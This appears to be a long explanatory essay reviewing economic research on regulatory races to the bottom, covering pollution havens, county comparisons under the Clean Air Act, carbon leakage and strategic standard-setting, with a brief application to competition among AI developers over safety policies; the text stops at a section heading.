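# What research on environmental, labor and corporate-law races to the bottom teaches about measuring AI safety standards

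## What a race to the bottom claims, and which parts can be tested

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their standards because others have lowered theirs, and end up with lower standards than each would choose without the competition. The rivals are usually governments, and the standards are rules that cost businesses money, such as limits on pollution, protections for workers, or the duties that company directors owe to shareholders. Saleska and Engel (1998) recount in *Facts Are Stubborn Things* that the idea was long a central argument in the United States for national minimum standards under statutes such as the Clean Air Act. According to this argument, states would otherwise compete for factories by weakening their rules, and only a federal minimum could stop them.

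In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz attacked that argument, claiming that competition among states for industry should make people better off. Under his definition, which his critics accepted, a race to the bottom requires that a competing state adopt a weaker standard than an otherwise identical "island" state without rivals would, and that the weaker standard leave society worse off. Much of the debate that followed was theoretical, as Saleska and Engel complained.

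### Five links

Testing the claim is awkward because it is really five claims in a row:

1. Strict rules raise the costs of the firms they bind.
2. Firms or capital that can move leave for places with weaker rules, or never arrive.
3. Governments expect this and watch what their rivals do.
4. Each cut by one government provokes further cuts by others.
5. Standards end below the level people would choose without the competition.

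"Strictness" here means how much a rule demands of those it binds, both as written and as enforced. A state can weaken a standard by sending fewer inspectors, without changing the text.

Evidence for one link does little to support the next. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (2004) makes this point about a related claim, that freer trade moves polluting industry to countries with weak rules because their rules are weak. For that claim to be true, stricter rules must reduce a country's exports of dirty goods at the margin. But they could do so and the claim could still be false, since other influences on trade may outweigh the effect. Even the full claim covers only links 1 and 2. In Copeland and Taylor's 1994 model, poor countries have weaker rules because their residents, being poorer, put a lower value on clean air, and dirty industry moves there when trade opens. But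 governments in the model don't react strategically to one another, so there is no race, and trade leaves people better off.

Researchers often tested the early links and drew conclusions about the late ones. The theory predicts a change in the rules themselves, but when Holzinger and Sommerer reviewed the environmental studies in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, they found that none measured a regulatory race directly. Some measured compliance costs, trade or plant location. Others measured air and water quality, which depends on enforcement and the level of industrial activity as well as on the law.

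### When competition among governments works, and when it fails

Link 5 is the hardest to establish, because competition can lower a standard without doing harm. The optimistic tradition goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people choose among towns much as shoppers choose among goods. In his model, according to Stoddard's *Charles M. Tiebout, A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures, 1956*, residents reveal what they want by "voting with their feet", people with similar tastes for public services gather in the same places, and eventually nobody can gain by moving. Tiebout presented it as a deliberately extreme model with extreme assumptions.

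In the race-to-the-bottom story, firms move rather than his households. The standard model of this comes from a 1988 article by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, which both sides of the legal debate later cited. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes it plainly. In the model, each jurisdiction contains identical workers who cannot leave. Capital moves freely to wherever it earns most after tax. More capital makes workers more productive and so raises their wages. Pollution stays within the jurisdiction's borders. Each government chooses a tax on capital and a cap on emissions.

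In this model, competition drives the net tax on capital to zero, so capital pays only for the public services it uses. A higher tax would drive away capital, and residents would lose more in wages than the tax raised. The government then loosens the emissions cap as long as the extra wages exceed what residents would pay for the cleaner air. The wages given up for cleaner air are also its cost to society as a whole, so each government sets the same cap a benevolent planner would, even though capital is perfectly mobile and governments compete for it as hard as they can.

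The result depends on the zero tax. Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* shows that governments make inefficient environmental choices when they tax capital at a positive rate, or when residents differ from one another. Suppose, for example, that a looser cap would raise wages by $100 and do $120 of damage to residents' air. A government with no net tax on capital would refuse it, but one that would also collect $30 in tax from the incoming capital would count a gain of $130 and accept. The country gains nothing from the $30, because another government has lost it.

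Revesz accepts this and points out that rules can also be too strict. A state that subsidizes capital, perhaps for the publicity of landing a big plant, has a reason to make its pollution rules too strict, to limit the cost of the subsidy. In other models he cites, where large plants have lower unit costs, competition can also produce rules that are too lax or too strict. He also warns that if states do race and a federal law stops them from competing on pollution, they can compete on worker safety instead. Someone who tracked only pollution rules would then wrongly conclude that the race had ended.

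Revesz's opponents start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. If two states are in that position and defecting means relaxing a standard, both will relax it. Saleska and Engel object that Revesz never explained why the Oates and Schwab model should describe real states better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The objection is fair, but his opponents also need to explain why their model would fit better. In *Thinking about Environmental Federalism*, Oates conceded that realistic changes to the models can produce excessively lax standards, but added that theory does not show how large the distortion would be and that there was little systematic evidence of a race.

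### Cuts that rest on a mistaken belief

Both theories take link 2 for granted, assuming that firms respond to strictness and governments respond to firms. In *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, Engel (1997) surveyed state environmental regulators and others with influence over the rules, and compared their answers with existing studies of where firms locate. A substantial minority of US states had at some point relaxed their standards out of concern about losing industry. The location studies, however, found that environmental rules had little influence on where plants went. In one of them, which Saleska and Engel cite, the economist Timothy Bartik estimated that a state moving from average strictness on particulates into the strictest third would lose at most 3.3% of its new plants, compared with 30 to 40% for a comparable change in the unionized share of its workforce.

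So link 4 can operate even when officials are wrong about link 2. Officials who think firms will leave may cut standards, and rivals who share that belief may follow, even if firms hardly notice the cuts. Saleska and Engel argue that such cuts make sense for officials even when they don't benefit the state. A governor who relaxes a permit can take credit for a factory that later opens, whether or not the change influenced the firm. A weak relocation effect therefore does not show that standards are safe from competition, and standards can fall even when firms would not have moved.

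It is less clear whether such cuts also satisfy link 5. Saleska and Engel scored states by how many instances of competitive relaxation their regulators reported, then compared the scores with economic growth. They found no sign that competing states grew faster. States whose water regulators reported more relaxation did have worse water quality, with a correlation of −0.5, but there was no significant relationship for air. They concluded that these states gave up environmental quality and gained nothing in return. However, this is a simple correlation across states, and struggling states have more reason to compete, which could hide a real benefit.

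Revesz also objected that the original standards might have been too strict, in which case cutting them was an improvement. Saleska and Engel reply that both formal models assume an island state gets its standards right, and that theories of interest-group politics predict rules that are too weak, since a few polluting firms organize more easily than a large public. But a full accounting would have to include the money a looser rule saves local firms even if none of them moves, and Saleska and Engel acknowledge that they did not attempt one.

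### The reaction function

Links 3 and 4 are about how one government responds to another, and economists describe such a response with a reaction function, a rule linking one party's chosen standard to the standards of its rivals. Take two states whose standards, on some scale of strictness, are *s*₁ and *s*₂:

*s*₁ = *a*₁ + 0.5 × *s*₂

*s*₂ = *a*₂ + 0.5 × *s*₁

The terms *a*₁ and *a*₂ stand for all the domestic factors that affect each state's standard, such as voters' preferences, income or the strength of local industry. The slope, 0.5, means that each state moves its standard half a point for every point its rival moves. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both 5, both equations hold only when both standards are 10.

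If *a*₁ falls to 2, say because an industry-friendly party wins an election in state 1, state 1 first cuts its standard from 10 to 7. State 2 responds by cutting its own to 8.5, which leads state 1 to cut again to 6.25, and the cuts keep shrinking until the standards settle at 6 and 8. State 2's standard has fallen by two points although its own politics did not change. State 1's has fallen by four, three because of its own politics and one because state 2 cut its standard in response.

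The same positive slope can also raise standards: if *a*₁ rises from 5 to 8, they settle at 14 and 12. A positive slope spreads increases as well as decreases from one state to the other. A race to the bottom therefore requires a positive slope, but finding one does not prove a race. The slope also can't establish link 5. Whether a pair of standards at 10 is too low depends on what each state would have chosen alone, which the equations do not include.

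A positive slope need not involve mobile firms either. In *Strategic Interaction Among Governments*, Brueckner (2003) sorts the models behind such studies into two families. In resource-flow models, governments affect one another by attracting something mobile, such as capital. In spillover models, one government's policy affects its neighbor directly, as when pollution drifts across the border. Both families produce reaction functions, so a nonzero slope is evidence that governments interact but doesn't show why they do.

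### Telling matching from coincidence

Two other states might ignore each other, so their slopes are zero. Both standards start at 10. A national recession then frightens voters in both states, and each state cuts its standard to 7. A researcher who sees only these figures could draw a line through the points (10, 10) and (7, 7) and get a slope of 1, although the true slope is zero. The recession is a common shock, an event that moves several parties' standards at once and can make them appear to be matching each other.

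Researchers usually guard against this first with fixed effects, which are separate constants in a statistical model for each state or each year. State constants absorb lasting differences between states, such as a long tradition of strict rules, while year constants absorb whatever affected every state equally that year. In the recession example, the year constants account for the whole drop, so no matching remains. Year constants fail when a shock hits some states harder than others, because the uneven part stays in the data.

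A second problem remains even without shocks, because each standard in the two-state example depends on the other. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ vary independently and equally widely, a straight-line fit of one standard on the other gives a slope of 0.8, when the true response is 0.5. This problem can be avoided with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that moves the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The election in state 1 would qualify if local matters decided it and it had no direct effect on state 2. It moved state 1's standard by four points and state 2's by two, and two divided by four gives the true response of 0.5. If a national swing had put the same party into office in both states, the election would not be a valid instrument. The data alone can seldom confirm that an instrument affects the outcome only through the suspected cause.

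A natural experiment uses an outside event or rule that changes conditions for one group but not for a comparable one. For example, the Clean Air Act imposes stricter requirements on areas that fail to meet federal air-quality limits than on areas that meet them, and researchers have compared what happened to industry in the two groups. The comparison depends on the assumption that industry would otherwise have developed similarly in both.

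Corporate taxation shows how much these choices can matter. No American state offered an investment tax credit in 1968. By 2006, 24 had adopted one at some point and other taxes on capital had also fallen, which looked like a race to the bottom. *Tax Competition Among U.S. States* (Chirinko and Wilson, 2011) used instruments to estimate how the 48 contiguous states responded to each other's capital taxes from 1965 to 2006. It let national shocks affect each state differently and allowed for delayed responses, since capital takes years to move. With both allowances, the estimated slope was negative, so when other states cut their taxes on capital, a state tended in time to raise its own. Leaving out either allowance made the slope positive, as in most earlier work.

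A state whose neighbors raise taxes gains capital and can use the extra income to cut its own taxes. Chirinko and Wilson conclude that the long decline in capital taxes came from states responding together to common shocks, and that restricting tax competition would do little to stop it. This is a minority finding. Holzinger and Sommerer, for instance, treat it as settled that competition drives capital taxes down. But it shows that how a study handles shocks and delays can change the sign of the estimated effect as well as its size.

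### Races, chill and races upward

Competition can stop standards from rising without making them fall, an effect called regulatory chill. Suppose that people in two states grow richer and would like to raise a standard from 10 to 14, but each government stays at 10 for fear of losing firms. Grether and de Melo (2004), in *Globalization and Dirty Industries*, describe one route to chill, in which companies threaten to relocate to block stricter rules. Because no standard is cut in these cases, a researcher has to detect chill by estimating where the standard would have gone otherwise. Link 5 is hard to test because it requires the same estimate.

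Holzinger and Sommerer followed 17 environmental rules in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. They counted 918 changes, of which 865 made the rules stricter and 53 loosened them, though 16 of the 53 reflected only a new way of testing car exhaust. This is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom in written rules. It cannot rule out chill, because competition might have made some of the 865 increases smaller and prevented further increases altogether. Studies can also deliberately combine lowered standards with chill. The survey behind Saleska and Engel's scores added together answers about standards that a state had relaxed, had failed to adopt or had failed to enforce.

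Rivals may also push one another to raise standards, in a race to the top. In the usual example, California tightened its limits on car exhaust and other American states followed. Scholars call this pattern the California effect.

### Where researchers tested the chain

Most of the evidence comes from three bodies of research. The largest is on pollution, because there are data on emissions and compliance costs. Another covers labor standards, including wages, safety and the right to organize, usually among countries competing for investment and export orders. The oldest is on corporate law. Economists and lawyers first used the idea of regulatory competition to explain how American states compete to charter companies, and in 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware was leading the others to lower their standards. Link 2 works differently in corporate law because a company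 can change its state of incorporation by filing papers, without moving any workers.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. The paper argues that governments use AI rules, along with privacy and intellectual-property law, to promote national interests against one another, while companies maneuver among governments and sometimes try to capture the rules. It describes the result as a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between jurisdictions, and a patchwork of national regimes. The argument draws on past cases in fields such as privacy and cloud computing, and the paper does not estimate any of the five links.

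In AI, developers as well as governments can be the rivals, because developers write safety policies of their own. If a developer weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so, that would be an example of link 4, even though no government was involved and no business relocated.

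## Whether strict environmental rules move industry

The first two links of the chain are that strict rules raise firms' costs, and that firms that can move then leave or never arrive. Link 1 holds for pollution rules, but the costs are small in most industries. From 1973 to 1994 the US Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers on their abatement costs, or what they spend to control pollution. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) used the survey for 1977 to 1986 and found that abatement cost the average industry 1.22% of its value added, roughly the value of what it makes minus the materials it buys. The share ranged from 0.025% for publishers of periodicals to 11.8% for producers of metals such as copper and aluminum, and on average it about doubled over the period. These figures cover only running costs, so they leave out equipment and plants that firms didn't build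 because of the rules.

Link 2 took much longer to test. The early studies mostly found that firms did not respond to stricter rules, and economists spent the next two decades working out whether that was true or a result of the methods they had used.

### Comparisons across countries and industries

The early studies used cross-sections, which compare different places or industries at one time. In 1990 the economist James Tobey compared 23 countries using data for 1977. According to Grether and de Melo's summary, he measured strictness on a seven-point scale and tested whether countries with stricter policies had lower net exports from industries with high pollution-control costs. Strictness did not explain the differences in net exports, but with only 23 countries, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

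*Environmental Impacts of a North American Free Trade Agreement* (Grossman and Krueger, 1993) compared industries rather than countries. Critics of NAFTA feared that American factories would move to Mexico to escape strict environmental rules. If weaker Mexican rules were already attracting polluting production, the United States should have been importing more from Mexico in industries where reducing pollution was expensive at home. In some regressions, Grossman and Krueger found a statistically significant relationship in the opposite direction.

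In 1995, Jaffe, Peterson, Portney and colleagues reviewed such studies in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* and found little evidence that environmental rules had greatly harmed American manufacturers. Most of the estimates were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to how the researcher set up the test.

Cross-sectional comparisons can hide a real effect, however. Suppose that without strict rules, a state with a deep harbor would have 100 factories and an inland state would have 50. The factories pollute the harbor state's air, so its voters demand a strict rule, and the state loses 10 factories as a result. The inland state has clean air and never adopts such a rule. A researcher who compares the two finds 90 factories in the state with the strict rule and 50 in the state without it, and may conclude that strict rules do no harm to industry,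 or even attract it.

One error is that the states differ in something the researcher may not have measured, the harbor. The other is that the factories led to the strict rule, so causation runs partly from factories to rules, the reverse of what the researcher is testing. Measuring the harbor would help with the first error, but researchers can rarely list every advantage a place has.

### Following the same places and industries over time

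With data for several years, a researcher can compare a state before and after it adopts a strict rule. If a state with a harbor had 100 factories before the rule and 90 after, the harbor can't explain the drop, because it was there all along. Fixed effects make this comparison for many states or industries at once.

Keller and Levinson (2002) applied the method to foreign investment in US states from 1977 to 1994. They adjusted each state's abatement costs for its mix of industries, because oil refineries spend more on abatement than printers do even under identical rules. They found that higher relative costs moderately deterred foreign investors.

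Later checks produced both smaller and larger estimates. Henderson and Millimet reanalyzed the data without assuming a particular shape for the relationship, in a paper with the same main title as the original, *Pollution Abatement Costs and Foreign Direct Investment Inflows to U.S. States*. Some of the results did not hold up, and the effects varied by state and were generally smaller. But the estimates grow when the analysis allows for states setting their rules partly in response to investment. The deterrent effect probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

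Levinson and Taylor ran the old and new tests on the same trade data, which shows how the change of method affected the results. They examined US trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. For each industry, they measured net imports (imports minus exports) as a share of the value of the American industry's shipments. Each estimate below is the percentage-point change in that share associated with a one-percentage-point rise in abatement costs as a share of value added. A positive number means that higher costs go with more net imports, as a pollution haven effect predicts.

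| Method used by Levinson and Taylor | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparing industries' averages | −0.019 | 1.40 |
| Comparing changes between 1977 and 1986 | 0.077 | 1.23 |
| Fixed effects for industries and years | 0.064 | 0.529 |
| Fixed effects with instrumental variables | 0.144 | 0.792 |

The simple comparison finds no effect for Mexico and a very large one for Canada. Levinson and Taylor argue that it mostly picked up other advantages the two countries had. Canada has forests, ores and cheap access to other resources, and the industries that use them are dirty, while Mexico had an advantage in industries that need a lot of labor and happen to be relatively clean. This is more plausible than the literal reading, in which American industry was leaving strict rules at home for a rich country that also had strict rules, and ignoring a poor country with weak ones.

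When the analysis used changes over time, the estimate for Mexico turned positive and the Canadian estimate shrank. The unmeasured differences had hidden an effect for Mexico and exaggerated one for Canada. The same fault can therefore make a haven effect look too large, although the early studies are often said to have been biased against finding havens.

The fixed-effects estimates imply a small dollar effect on trade. For the average industry, abatement costs rose by 0.64 percentage points of value added over the period, and annual shipments were worth $15.6 billion. With the estimate of 0.064 for Mexico, that means about $6 million more in net imports from Mexico a year (0.0064 × 0.064 × $15.6 billion). By comparison, two-way trade with Mexico in the average industry grew by $154 million over the same period.

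### When the dirtiest plant leaves

Measuring strictness by what firms spend creates another problem, which fixed effects do not correct. When a strict rule drives a dirty plant abroad, the survey no longer includes that plant's spending.

Suppose an industry has two plants of equal size. Abatement costs are 6% of value added at the first and 2% at the second, so the industry's average is 4%. A new rule raises the first plant's costs to 10% and leaves the second's unchanged. If both plants stayed, the average would rise to 6%. Instead, the first plant moves abroad, and its customers import what it used to make. Only the second plant is left in the survey, so the measured average falls to 2% while imports rise.

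A researcher with only the industry averages would see abatement costs fall by two percentage points while imports rose, and would conclude that lower costs go with more imports. That is the opposite of the pollution haven effect, even though the rule drove out dirty plants and raised imports, as the effect predicts. A stronger effect makes the average more misleading because more dirty plants leave.

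Fixed effects can't correct this error because it is in the changes over time, which fixed effects leave in the data. More detailed data would help only partly. Levinson and Taylor recalculated American abatement costs from 1974 to 1994, holding the mix of industries at its 1974 level. The recalculated costs rose more than the published totals, and the gap widened with finer industry categories. They suspected that the mix was also shifting within their finest categories, but could not check. The shift also has causes other than environmental rules, so not all of it is evidence that plants left to avoid them.

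The bias may not always hide a haven effect. Some dirty plants, such as those beside a mine, can hardly move, while cleaner assembly plants can. Suppose the rule in the example had also raised the second plant's costs slightly, to 3%, and that plant had left instead. The measured average would have jumped from 4% to 10%, though the rule raised the original two plants' average cost only to 6.5%. Imports would have risen moderately alongside a large measured rise in costs. The effect per point of cost would again look too small, this time because the measured rise in costs overstated the actual one.

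Foreign rules cause a related difficulty. If Mexico tightens its rules, some dirty production stays in or returns to the United States. That lowers American imports and raises the average abatement cost of American industry, though no American rule has changed. Levinson and Taylor had no data on Mexican or Canadian rules, so they could not remove this influence directly.

### Replacing the measured cost with a predicted one

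They used instrumental variables, looking for something that changed the strictness an industry faced for reasons unrelated to that industry's own trade. They chose geography, because American states set much of environmental policy and different industries cluster in different states. If a state becomes stricter because of what other industries do there, an industry concentrated in that state faces higher costs for reasons unrelated to its own trade.

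One group of instruments measured pollution from other industries in the states where an industry operated. For example, one industry might have had 80% of its 1977 value added in state A and 20% in state B, and a second industry the reverse. If pollution from other industries later rises from 100 to 150 in state A and stays at 100 in state B, the average weighted by 1977 value added rises to 140 for the first industry and 110 for the second. The first should therefore face more pressure for strict rules. Because the weights stay fixed at their 1977 values, a plant that later moves abroad does not change the prediction, which removes the error in the two-plant example.

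Levinson and Taylor estimated emissions of 14 pollutants in this way and added another instrument based on average incomes, since richer residents tend to demand cleaner air. To reduce the risk that trade affected the states' policies, they left out states bordering Mexico when studying trade with Mexico, and did the same for Canada.

The instruments raised the Mexican estimate from 0.064 to 0.144 and the Canadian one from 0.529 to 0.792. For the average industry, the predicted increase in net imports from Mexico rose from $6 million to $14 million a year, and from Canada from $53 million to $79 million. The larger figures would account for about a tenth of the growth in two-way trade. The effect could be far greater in the 20 industries whose costs rose most. For these industries, the same estimates predict $82 million more in net imports from Mexico, compared with $143 million of growth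 in two-way trade. This prediction applies an average response to unusual industries, and Levinson and Taylor warn that it may not be accurate.

The direction of the correction held up well, but its size varied a lot. Changing the instruments, excluding industries that dominated a state's economy or allowing for oil prices left every estimate positive and above the fixed-effects one. The estimates ranged from 0.080 to 0.300 for Mexico and from 0.571 to 1.73 for Canada.

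The instruments may also be flawed. For Mexico, they predicted abatement costs less strongly than a common rule of thumb requires, and weak instruments can give misleading results. Many of the predictions also had the wrong sign. Industries surrounded by growing pollution tended to have falling relative abatement costs, although the argument for the instruments was that pollution leads to stricter rules. The measures of different pollutants moved so closely together that their separate signs are hard to interpret, but the wrong signs still weaken that argument.

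A standard test of whether the instruments give consistent results raised a more serious concern. If each instrument affects trade only through abatement costs, they should all give about the same estimate of the effect. Every set of instruments failed the test, so some of them may have influenced trade in another way. The fixed-effects estimates, which do not use the instruments, also show net imports rising with abatement costs. But the claim that the true effect is about twice as large for Mexico relies on the instruments, so it is much less secure.

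### Comparing counties under the Clean Air Act

Natural experiments don't rely on the survey of abatement costs. The Clean Air Act holds every American county to the same federal limits on pollutants including ozone, sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and airborne particles. For each limit, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes a county as in attainment if it meets the limit and in nonattainment if it doesn't. Plants that emit the pollutant face stricter oversight in a nonattainment county than similar plants do elsewhere.

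This has two advantages over comparing states. The limits are federal, so a county can't choose a weaker one to attract a factory. A county can also fail for one pollutant and pass for another, so the extra oversight applies to some of its plants but not others.

Vernon Henderson used the design in 1996 to study ozone rules and found that polluting industries spread out from nonattainment counties into attainment ones. *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) followed plants over about three decades and found that far fewer new polluting plants opened in nonattainment counties than otherwise would have, with the strongest effect among large plants. New plants are more likely to show an effect because a firm choosing a site has no existing factory to abandon and the rules are stricter for new equipment than for old.

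*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) also covered existing plants, using 1.75 million plant observations from the Census of Manufactures. Its preferred model had separate constants for each plant, for each industry in each period and for each county in each period. In an invented example, polluting plants shrink by 8% and clean plants by 3% in a nonattainment county, while polluting plants grow by 1% and clean plants by 2% in an attainment county. Polluting plants did five percentage points worse than clean plants in the first county, a comparison that removes the effect of a local recession that hit both kinds of plant. They did one point worse in the second county, which a general decline in polluting industries could explain. The remaining four points are the estimated effect of the stricter oversight.

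Greenstone estimated that, relative to attainment counties, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987. He considered the losses substantial for those counties but modest compared with American manufacturing as a whole.

The 590,000 figure is a loss relative to attainment counties, not the number of jobs the Clean Air Act destroyed, though people often quote it that way. Relocation within the country counts twice in such a comparison, once as a loss in the regulated county and again as a gain in the county it is measured against. For example, if two counties each have 1,000 jobs in polluting plants and stricter oversight in one leads firms to move 100 jobs to the other, the counties end up with 900 and 1,100 jobs. The gap is 200, although the country has lost no jobs. If the 100 jobs had disappeared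 instead, the gap would have been only 100.

The estimate could also understate job losses. The Clean Air Act brought new rules to attainment counties too, and the comparison leaves out any jobs lost to those rules because it measures only the difference between the two groups of counties. So researchers can't turn the estimate into a national total without knowing where the plants went.

This matters less for a race among American states. A governor loses a factory whether it reopens in the next state or in Mexico, and relocation inside the country is what a state government would fear. Greenstone's result is therefore good evidence for link 2 among American jurisdictions, but poor evidence on whether strict American rules create pollution havens abroad.

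The exact number is also somewhat uncertain. An earlier draft of the study, Greenstone (1998), reported a loss of about 100,000 jobs, $50 billion in capital and $30 billion in output. The estimated job loss grew almost sixfold between the versions, while the capital loss fell. Both versions estimate losses, and the published version reports that its findings hold across many specifications. The early data are also a problem. Before 1978, the EPA assigned nonattainment status to air-quality regions rather than single counties, so county-level classifications for those years can put a plant in the wrong group.

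### Following firms and goods across borders

To find out whether production went abroad, Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, linked the county design to the foreign operations of American multinationals. She compared firms' overseas expansion when counties containing their American plants fell into nonattainment with their expansion when those counties did not.

The stricter oversight increased the firms' foreign assets in polluting industries by 5.3% and their output abroad by 9%. These are percentages of what the firms already had abroad, not the share of American production that moved. Large firms accounted for much of the increase. The heavily regulated firms did not favor developing countries over other destinations, which does not fit well with the idea that they were looking for weak rules. Firms may expand abroad simply because they already have foreign plants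 with room to grow.

This design revealed an effect that the raw totals do not show. Between 1982 and 1999, the foreign assets of American multinationals grew faster in clean industries than in dirty ones, because other factors also drove foreign investment.

Battery recycling is a clearer case of dirty work moving from a rich country to a poorer one. Melting down used car batteries to recover the lead pollutes the air around the plant. In 2009 a much stricter American limit on airborne lead took effect. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that airborne lead then fell sharply near the affected American plants, and exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Production at Mexican recycling plants increased compared with similar industries. The health of newborns worsened within two miles of those plants, compared with areas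 slightly farther away.

This study is strong because it observes several steps of the move, including the rule, the shipments, the foreign production and the harm. A general boom in Mexican industry would not explain why birth outcomes worsened close to the recycling plants but not a little farther out. Farber and Downing (2021), in *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?*, cite battery recycling as an example of production moving abroad. But the industry is a favorable case for finding a pollution haven, because trucks can carry batteries across a nearby border, lead is central to the recycling process, and the limit changed abruptly. An industry tied to its customers or to a local mine would probably respond less.

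### Carbon leakage

Researchers can also test link 2 by studying carbon leakage. Leakage occurs when a climate policy that cuts emissions in one country raises them in another, for instance because a steelmaker moves or loses customers to foreign rivals.

The most widely quoted figures count the emissions from making traded goods. Farber and Downing report that producing goods for export accounted for 13% of China's emissions and 20% of India's in 2015. They also cite an estimate that American emissions between 1990 and 2010 would have been 14% higher if they had included those from making the country's imports. But a country that imports shirts and steel would import the emissions from making them even if every country had the same climate policy, and the figures do not separate that trade from production that moved because of a policy.

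*The Competitiveness Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Policies* (Aldy and Pizer, 2015) isolates the effect of costs by using differences in energy prices as a stand-in for carbon policy. A carbon price would raise the cost of energy, so American manufacturers' past response to expensive energy suggests how they would respond to a carbon price. According to Farber and Downing, the estimated fall in output was 1.5% across manufacturing and 4.5 to 6.5% in energy-intensive industries such as steel, cement and paper. Rising imports explained only about one-sixth of the decline, or roughly 0.8 to 1.1% of output in energy-intensive industries. Foreign rivals did not replace the rest of the lost output, for example because customers bought less of the more expensive product.

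Firms may not treat a carbon price like any other rise in energy costs. A government can exempt or compensate them, and they may invest differently if they expect the policy to last.

Studies of policies already in force give mixed results. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) examined trade between countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and countries that had not. It found a leakage effect, in which the limits raised the carbon contained in the committed countries' imports from the others by around 8%. Because countries chose whether to accept limits, this result depends on how well the study corrects for that choice.

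The European Union's carbon market permits a closer comparison, because it covers only some plants and industries. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage in trade flows. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2024) compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14 to 16% without a detectable fall in activity, and showed no sign of having outsourced polluting production.

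These results come largely from years when carbon prices were low and the industries most exposed to foreign competition received many of their permits free. They are good evidence that modest carbon prices combined with free permits caused little leakage, but they do not show that leakage would stay low if prices rose much higher or the free permits ended.

### Why a haven effect does not prove the haven hypothesis

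Most of the better-designed studies found that stricter rules reduced polluting production or investment at the margin, which is called a haven effect. Taylor distinguished this effect from the haven hypothesis, the stronger claim that weak rules draw dirty industry to a country when trade becomes freer. He argues that small haven effects count against the hypothesis because other influences on trade will outweigh them.

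*Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that several trade studies, including Levinson and Taylor's, agree that stricter American policy raises net imports but do not examine how or where it changes foreign production. More imports from Mexico could come from a new plant built to avoid American rules, from an existing plant that won more customers, or from goods that Mexico would otherwise have sold elsewhere.

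Worldwide patterns give the hypothesis only weak support. Grether and de Melo followed trade in the products of five dirty industries, including steel, chemicals and paper, across 52 countries from 1981 to 1998. Developing countries' share of world exports of these products grew, as the hypothesis predicts. But their share of all exports grew faster, so they were becoming less specialized in dirty goods, with exceptions in particular industries. When Grether and de Melo modeled trade between pairs of countries, they found no effect of differences in regulation, and transport costs appeared to slow any relocation.

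Research on where multinationals invest mostly supports the same conclusion. *Pollution Havens and Foreign Direct Investment* (Smarzynska and Wei, 2001) studied 534 multinationals and their investments in 24 former communist economies. It found that weak standards had very little influence, even after accounting for corruption, which can both deter investors and weaken enforcement. *Are Foreign Investors Attracted to Weak Environmental Regulations?* (Dean, Lovely and Wang, 2009) measured standards by the pollution charges that Chinese provinces actually collected. Provinces with weak standards attracted polluting joint ventures funded through Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but weak standards did not significantly attract investors from elsewhere.

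A natural experiment in China produced a similar split. In 1998 the central government imposed tougher pollution rules on some cities but not others. *Does Environmental Regulation Drive Away Inbound Foreign Direct Investment?* (Cai et al., 2016) compared dirty and clean industries in the two groups of cities before and after the change. Multinationals from countries with stricter protections than China's did not respond to the tougher rules, while those from countries with weaker protections responded strongly. This is a haven effect, but not among the rich-country firms that the haven hypothesis is mainly about.

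The best evidence on the other side comes from Kellenberg's (2009) *An Empirical Investigation of the Pollution Haven Effect with Strategic Environment and Trade Policy*. He allowed for governments choosing environmental and trade policies strategically, and studied the growth of American multinationals' foreign affiliates between 1999 and 2003. In the fifth of countries where affiliates grew fastest, declines in the relative strictness and enforcement of environmental rules accounted for as much as 8.6% of the growth. Among developing and transition economies, they accounted for about 32%. If that estimate is right, weak rules contributed substantially to growth in some countries, though most of the growth had other causes.

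Even with better methods, the smaller claim is still disputed. Mulatu (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, reviewed the country-level studies and judged the evidence inconclusive despite the corrections for unmeasured differences and two-way causation. He also thought the evidence left the Porter hypothesis largely intact. This hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, holds that well-designed regulation can prompt innovations that repay some or all of its cost.

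He is right that many studies still disagree and that the size of the effect is unsettled. But the haven effect appears in the county comparisons, Hanna's firms and the battery trade as well as in the country-level studies. These findings rely on different data, so if the effect weren't real, they would all have to share the same error by chance. Studies of broad trade data that find no harm to competitiveness are also weak evidence for Porter, because the composition bias alone could produce that result.

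The evidence therefore supports link 2 in a limited form. Strict rules moved some polluting production, especially new plants and industries that could move cheaply, and it often went to another county or another rich country. There is much less evidence that weak rules drew the world's dirty industry to poor countries.

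## Whether governments match each other's environmental cuts

Strict environmental rules lead some firms to relocate, and officials may overestimate how many. Links 3 and 4 cover whether governments respond by watching their rivals, and whether a cut by one leads others to cut.

Surveys of officials give the most direct evidence on link 3. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, Konisky (2007) reports that almost half of the senior state environmental officials he surveyed thought companies considered enforcement important when deciding where to build. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* also found that state regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. But officials can worry about industry without changing a rule, so researchers test link 4 by comparing what governments did with what their rivals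 did.

### The spatial-lag regression

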